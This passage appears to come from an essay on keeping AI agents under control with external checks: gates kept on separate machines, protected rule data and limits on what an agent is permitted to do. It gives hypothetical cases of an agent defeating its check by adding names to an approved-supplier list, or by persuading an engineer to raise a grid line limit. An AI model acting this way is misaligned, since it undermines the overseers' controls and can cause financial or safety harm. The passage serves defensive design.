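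The last column is usually the easiest to improve. The Lean community checked an export file that couldn't run code, and a company can similarly keep an agent's gate on a separate computer, with rules the agent can read but not change. The facts those rules rely on need the same protection. If the agent in the payment example can add names to the list of approved suppliers, it can pay anyone, up to the daily limit.

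Which row applies depends more on what an AI is allowed to do than on how general it is. If a language model can only submit generator settings to a grid's dispatch check, it is constrained in the same way as a small neural network trained for that task. If it can also email the control room and persuade an engineer to raise a line's limit, the check will test its next proposal against a limit that the model helped set.
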